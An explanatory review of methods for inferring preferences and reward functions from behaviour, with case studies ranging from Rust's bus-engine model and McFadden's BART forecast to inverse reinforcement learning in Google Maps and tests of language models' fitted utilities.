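Centaur usually sees a participant's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, so it could do well partly by learning that people repeat their choices. As a harder test, Binz and colleagues had it complete three experiments in which the only earlier choices it saw were its own. Its average score in one of them, a game with two options, was 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8. It also explored uncertain options about as much as people did.

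To compare how people and the language model Centaur explore, researchers estimated how much each valued rewards and new information. Researchers can thus fit a utility function to Centaur's behaviour even though nobody built one into the model.

Centaur's accuracy is of limited use for finding out what participants want. Someone who picks the worse option in the two-option game may be exploring, confused or bored, and Centaur can predict the choice without distinguishing these reasons.

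### Foresight that depends on the situation

Keeping an explicit reward function but modelling people's planning more realistically can also improve predictions. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a highway-overtaking game. They trained four planners that shared one reward function but looked different distances ahead, from 2 to 10 steps when crossing and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds when overtaking. Another network then learned how much weight to give each planner in each situation. By contrast, the AIRL method described earlier assumes that players consider all future rewards.

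The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched the player's, on maps and traffic patterns held back from training.

| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, full foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planner with limited foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Four planners, fixed weights in each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Four planners, weights that vary with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
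| Behavioural cloning, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting foresight and letting it vary with the situation both helped. Behavioural cloning still predicted individual actions best, as one might expect, since it is trained directly on them. But it did slightly worse than the new method when the learners played whole games. In the overtaking game, the new method's success rate differed from each player's by an average of 11.9 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for cloning.

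The learned reward function was not simply a copy of the policy. In all ten traffic situations the researchers examined in the crossing game, it assigned a higher reward to walking forward than to standing still, although players stood still more often in six of them, as one would expect of people who want to cross but are waiting for a gap. The rewards also changed little with the planner. Those from AIRL and the new method correlated at 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, nearly as closely as those from repeated runs of one method. Both methods could still share the same error. The tests used the same two games throughout, so they don't show whether the rewards would predict behaviour in a game with different rules.

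The evidence that the method measures people's real foresight is weaker. Players whose inferred foresight varied more tended to be less anxious, but the correlation was only −0.30 and was no longer significant after controlling for players' scores. More impulsive players showed a larger drop in foresight near vehicles in one game and a larger rise in the other. The drop was not statistically significant, and the measure for the overtaking game varied considerably between training runs.

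### Offering language models what they prefer

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions and change one detail at a time, which makes it easier to test a utility function on choices presented in a different format from the ones it was fitted to. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains: religions, animals, countries and political policies. In the first three, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a particular country. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a utility function to each model's choices in each domain. These 28 functions predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%.

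The experiment then used the outcomes as incentives. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a competition. It was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. A panel of three language models then compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

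If the utilities worked as incentives, models should have written better entries when they stood to gain a preferred outcome. Across 8,400 pairs, those entries won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
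| Urges the model to do well | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models could therefore write better entries, and the judges could recognise them. Larger differences in utility had no effect, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

The 94.4% figure shows that a model answers this type of question consistently, but not whether the ranking affects what the model does when it isn't asked to choose between outcomes.

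The null result has more than one explanation. The benefit of extra effort is the utility at stake multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning, so a model that thought extra effort wouldn't improve its chances, or didn't believe in the sponsor, would have no reason to try harder even for an outcome it strongly wanted. The models wrote worse entries for harmful outcomes under similar rules, which is some evidence against this explanation. But they may have done so because of a trained reluctance to help with anything harmful, whatever they believed about the competition.

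Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences found this way are not necessarily a safety concern. That conclusion is reasonable for the quality of writing, but they also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do. The preferences may matter more in decisions that resemble the original questions. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

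### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

A test of transfer can also fail because the new task requires planning and the fitted model ignores planning mistakes. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate both at once. Their language models played three games with a partner, in which they had to contribute to a common fund, prevent a shared loss or avoid exhausting a shared resource. The utility of a result is

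U = ( θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE ) / 10

where X is the player's earnings, Y the partner's earnings and E the effect on the environment. The weights θₘ, θₑ and θᵥ represent concern for earnings, equality and the environment, and θₐ is how much of the concern for earnings goes to the partner. Five more numbers describe the planner: how reliably it picks the better action, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it acts at random.

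Suppose that contributing a token lowers the player's payoff by a net 0.5 and raises the partner's by 0.9, and that the partner copies the player's previous move. A selfish player who plans ahead will contribute in the first round, because losing 0.5 now brings 0.9 in the next. A short-sighted player who cares equally about both players will also contribute, because 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.2. In the last round, the selfish player stops contributing but the short-sighted player continues, so choices in that round help to distinguish concern for the partner from foresight.

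The design removes some other ambiguities. The prompt includes the partner's rule, so if the player believes it, the researchers don't have to infer what the player expects the partner to do. The sizes of θₘ, θₑ and θᵥ must add up to 1, because otherwise stronger preferences would look the same as more reliable choices. The model also assumes that raising the value of an action never makes the player less likely to choose it, which excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's contrary planner.

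Abels and colleagues tested three language models in 500 scenarios per game. Estimating preferences and mistakes together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning. Preference models fitted to one game also had some predictive value in the others. This is better evidence of lasting preferences than accuracy within a single game, although some of the success may come from habits that carry over, such as repeating the last action. Preferences estimated from 15 separate choice tests, ten established and five designed for the study, did not consistently predict the language models' choices in the games.

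The researchers also instructed the models to adopt 24 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about their own earnings or giving equal weight to earnings and the environment. The inferred weights broadly matched these priorities, but varied across models and games. The instructions are the closest thing here to a known utility function, but a language model may not follow them, so a mismatch with the inferred weights could result from the model's behaviour or from an error in the method.

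## Inferred preferences tested on field data

Experimenters decide which choices people face, so a fitted utility function is usually tested on choices much like those it was fitted to. In ordinary life, the choices sometimes change, as when a railway opens or a government starts paying a subsidy. If preferences inferred before the change are separable, they should still predict people's choices correctly afterwards.

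Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel models, grade evidence by this kind of standard. Predicting held-back trips shows that a model works for the same people on the same roads. Predicting behaviour in a different setting tests whether the model transfers. To test whether it has recovered people's preferences, researchers need a real intervention or data where they already know the true preferences. Tran and colleagues find that evidence from real interventions remains limited.

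### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Each month Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, had to decide whether to keep each bus's engine running or replace it. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used Zurcher's records to infer the costs he was trying to minimise, and the study became the standard example of this kind of inference.

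The records covered 162 buses over about ten years. On average, Zurcher replaced an engine after five years and a little over 200,000 miles, but the mileage at replacement ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000. Rust fitted his model to 8,156 monthly decisions on 104 of the newer buses.

In the model, the state is the mileage since the last replacement. The cost of keeping an engine rises with mileage and includes maintenance and the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. Replacing the engine costs a fixed sum and resets the mileage to zero. Each option also has a Gumbel-distributed shock, which represents factors such as a full workshop or a driver's report that the bus is running smoothly.

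Rust estimated how quickly buses accumulate miles, how large the replacement cost is compared with the shocks, and how fast running costs rise. He assumed, rather than estimated, that Zurcher minimises expected discounted costs, knows the true mileage probabilities, and faces shocks that depend on the past only through mileage. He set the running cost of a new engine to zero because only differences in cost affect the decision. He also chose the discount factor himself, comparing a very patient Zurcher with one who ignores the future.

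The table shows both versions for the 37 buses bought in 1975, assuming that costs rise linearly. Replacing one of their engines cost $7,513, a figure used to convert the estimates into dollars.

| | Patient (factor 0.9999) | Ignores the future (factor 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles | $1.70 | about $70 |
| Extra monthly cost at 300,000 miles | about $100 | about $4,200 |
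| Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −3,304.2 | −3,306.0 |

The inferred cost differs by a factor of about 40 between the version in which Zurcher ignores the future and the one in which he plans ahead, but the two fit almost equally well. If Zurcher did ignore the future, a gap in fit this large would still arise about 5% of the time. The evidence against that version was much stronger when Rust combined all 104 buses, but the difference in fit disappeared when he let the cost curve take any shape. Rust preferred the version in which Zurcher plans ahead because the other implies an implausibly steep rise in running costs. Judging that rise implausible requires knowledge about buses that Zurcher's decisions alone could not have revealed.

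Rust also had to choose a shape for the cost curve. Some curves fitted about equally well but gave opposite forecasts above 300,000 miles, where he had few observations. He chose partly by asking Zurcher which of the resulting replacement rates looked most like his own practice.

Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier than in the 1975 ones, although the newer engines cost about 25% more to replace. According to the model, he did this because he thought their running costs rose more than twice as fast. This is plausible, but Rust had no maintenance bills to check it against, and any other reason Zurcher had for replacing those engines early would also have raised the estimate.

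The model was meant to forecast how many engines the company would buy at other prices. Prices had hardly varied, so past purchases gave little direct evidence of this. Both versions of Zurcher buy the same number at the actual price, but the one who ignores the future responds much more strongly when the price changes.

A simplified version without shocks shows why. If running costs rise by k per mile, a manager who ignores the future replaces the engine when one month's extra cost, k × mileage, reaches the replacement price. Doubling the price therefore doubles the mileage at replacement. A patient manager compares the price with all the extra costs since the last replacement, which grow with the square of the mileage, so doubling the price raises the mileage by only about 41%. Rust's study shows how to forecast replacement at a very different price but does not test such a forecast, because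 nobody observed Zurcher facing one.

### A railway that had not opened yet

Daniel McFadden, the economist whose model Rust later extended, set out in the early 1970s to forecast how many commuters would use the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), then under construction around San Francisco. In ACCESS Magazine (2002), he writes that his team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, then reinterviewed them in 1975, when the trains were running. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel* (1977) calls the opening an "exceptional opportunity" to test models of this kind.

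A program that had only stored how often people drove or took the bus could not have predicted how many would take the train. An analyst can forecast this by describing each way of travelling by features such as time and cost, inferring how much each feature matters, and scoring the train by its own features. Suppose that 73% of the time, commuters choose a bus over an otherwise identical one that is ten minutes slower. Ten minutes are then worth 1 unit of utility. If a train is ten minutes faster than the bus and otherwise the same, the model predicts about 2.7 train passengers for every bus passenger. This assumes that people dislike a minute on a train exactly as much as a minute on a bus, which nobody could check before the trains ran.

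The table compares McFadden's forecast with how people travelled to work after BART opened.

| Way of travelling to work | Actual share | Forecast share |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. BART's own early forecast for all trips in 1975 was also about twice the actual number, at 258,500 riders compared with 131,400 (ACCESS Magazine, 2016).

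McFadden's forecast for BART was partly lucky, since the same model was wrong by 4.1 percentage points for driving alone and 2.7 for the bus. Total shares also don't show whether a model predicted individual commuters' choices correctly, because a model that gave every commuter a 6.3% chance of taking BART would have produced the same total.

Preferences inferred before the trains ran gave a far better forecast than the official forecast. Describing journeys by a few features made this possible, but the accuracy also depended on the inferred weights, since other weights would have given a different forecast. But the model treats each journey as a single choice, so its success doesn't show that anyone can separate an action's immediate reward from the value of where it leads.

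Few later forecasts for other cities' rail systems came close to the actual numbers, even though McFadden's methods were available, according to the 2016 commentary in ACCESS Magazine. The commentary suggests that some of those forecasts were too optimistic for other reasons, so they are weak evidence against his methods.

### A school subsidy in Mexico

Mexico's government paid poor families to keep their children in school, and a field experiment compared families who were offered the money with a control group. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) fitted a model of families' decisions without using the subsidised families' response, then used the model to predict that response. Rawat and Rust report that the predictions were accurate but don't give the size of the errors.

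A model can predict the effect of a subsidy that the families in its data never received if the data include something with a similar effect, such as differences in children's potential wages. A child who goes to school gives up those wages. Suppose that among families without the subsidy, an extra 100 pesos in a child's potential wage lowers the log-odds of attending school by 0.5. If families treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of lost wages, a 200-peso subsidy will raise the log-odds by 1. A child with a 50% chance of attending would then have a 73% chance. The forecast would be wrong if parents felt obliged to spend the subsidy on schooling, or if the parent who received it had different priorities from the one who would have received the wages.

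This is a stronger test than predicting held-back choices, because the analysts had to predict the effect of a policy from the behaviour of people it didn't cover. But the subsidy changed only the reward for attending school, not the consequences of attending. As with the charge for walking in the gym example, an analyst who knows what the money is worth to a family can forecast the subsidy's effect without identifying a unique reward function.

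The result therefore supports the model's account of how families respond to money, but it doesn't show whether they value school for its own sake or for the jobs it leads to. Two models that differ on this point could both predict the effect of the subsidy, yet make different predictions about how families would respond if a new factory began hiring only people who had finished school.

Rawat and Rust also report that Lee, Sudhir and Wang's model of serial fiction accurately forecast a treatment group's behaviour. Its reward function is more flexible, using a neural network that takes the text of the chapters as input. The model still relies largely on the anchor assumption, that stopping has a reward of zero, to separate enjoyment of the current chapter from interest in the next.

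### The Danish car tax

Gillingham and colleagues' forecasts for Danish car taxes have not been tested this way, because Denmark has not made the change they studied. Rawat and Rust compare simulations of this kind to "crash testing" a policy before adopting it. The comparison describes the purpose of the simulations well, but engineers can also check a simulated crash against a real one.

The Danish forecasts have the same weakness as Rust's demand curves, because models that predict the same behaviour under the existing tax could predict different behaviour under a much lower one. The forecasts also depend on more than drivers' preferences. Cheaper new cars lower the value of used ones, so Gillingham and colleagues had to model how people trade cars and how prices adjust.

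If Denmark adopted the policy, researchers could check part of the forecast against records of car sales, tax revenue and emissions. They could not use these records to directly test the claim that most citizens would be better off, because that claim depends on the fitted utility function, and a different function could predict the same sales but a different effect on welfare.

### Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) used far more data than any of these studies, fitting a reward function to 110 million trips on a road network with about 200 million states. Their 16–24% improvement in "route quality" is an increase in how often the route with the highest inferred reward exactly matched the traveller's.

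For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% of trips, which Barnes and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, they rose from 44.8% to 55.6% in nine test areas, a relative improvement of about 24%. The baseline planner chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The test trips came from the same two-week period as the training trips, but on different dates.

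This measures how well the system predicts routes on a familiar network. It doesn't measure whether travellers were happier with the recommendations, or what they did after a road closed or a toll began. The trips also came from people who were using the app to navigate. When a driver follows its directions, the trip records the app's recommendation, which may not be the route the driver would have chosen.

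Barnes and colleagues compared several kinds of reward function in the nine test areas, which helps identify the source of the improvement. The table gives their results for driving, with the same learning algorithm used for all three inferred rewards.

| Reward function | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
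| Neural network using road features | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| Neural network plus a number for every link | 360 million | 50.3% |

The neural network improved on the hand-tuned planner by 3.5 percentage points, and giving each link in the road network its own parameter added a further 4 points. More than half of the gain came from parameters that describe particular pieces of road, and these can't help with a road that hasn't been built. Replacing the learning algorithm with the closest alternative changed the result by less than half a point.

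Some of the learned rewards compensate for mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The planner sent drivers on a long detour until the learned reward gave the gated section a large bonus, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. This improved the recommendations, but the bonus presumably didn't reflect a preference for that section. If someone later corrected the map and left the bonus in place, the planner would favour the road too much. The map's error had become part of the inferred reward, much as a person's false beliefs can.

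Barnes and colleagues also found that reward functions trained in one region did worse in others, and concluded that travellers' preferences vary from place to place. They may be right, but reward functions that had fitted local quirks of the roads and the map would produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that don't reflect travellers' real preferences.

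The reward function does transfer to new destinations. An ordinary route-finding program can use a single set of rewards to plan a trip between any two places. A table of turns would need a separate entry for each destination, which would multiply its size by the number of places people might go. Keeping the reward separate from the planner is therefore a practical advantage, even if the reward partly reflects the map's mistakes.

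### Clicks as signs of a hidden value

On social media, what people do can differ widely from what they want, because they often click on things they would rather not have seen. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, first examines this problem using an economic theory of temptation, in which a person chooses a menu, knowing that they may be tempted later, and then picks something from it.

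Someone who would rather eat healthily might choose a café that serves only salad over one that also serves burgers. A person who was never tempted would have no reason to avoid the longer menu. Milli shows that treating people as rational and ignoring temptation makes it impossible to recover the preferences they had before they were tempted. Comparisons between menus can reveal those preferences if people foresee their own temptation. For n items, the number of comparisons needed grows as n² log n, or as n log n if an approximate answer is enough. Clicks are more like choosing a meal than choosing a café, so they may reflect temptation rather than those earlier preferences.

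Milli's model of Twitter behaviour treats clicks, likes, replies and shares as noisy signs of a hidden variable, whether the user values a post. These signals alone don't determine what the hidden variable means, since it could represent outrage or boredom just as well. She therefore assumes that one rare signal, a request not to see similar posts again, is strong evidence that the user didn't value the post. How the other signals relate to this one determines what they indicate about value.

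In a simplified example, users click on 30% of the posts they ask not to see again. If those posts are typical of all the posts users don't value, the click rate for unvalued posts is 30%. If users also value half of all posts and click on 44%, the click rate for valued posts must be 58%, since the average of 30% and 58% is 44%. A click therefore raises the probability that a user values a post from 50% to only about 66%.

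The weak point is the assumption that the rejected posts are typical. People may ask to see less of posts that make them angry but scroll past dull ones. If they click more on the posts that anger them than on the dull ones, the 30% figure will be too high for unvalued posts as a whole, and the model will underestimate how strongly a click indicates value. As with an anchor action, a good fit to the rest of the data doesn't show that this assumption is right.

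Milli applied the method to millions of Twitter users and judged qualitatively how well the results captured the intended notion of value. This shows that the method works at scale and gives a measure a platform can use to rank posts. The study is weaker evidence about preferences than the BART forecast, which McFadden's team could compare with how people travelled. Twitter could check whether people come back more often when it ranks posts by inferred value, but this would not prove that they value the posts, because people also come back to things they wish they could give up.
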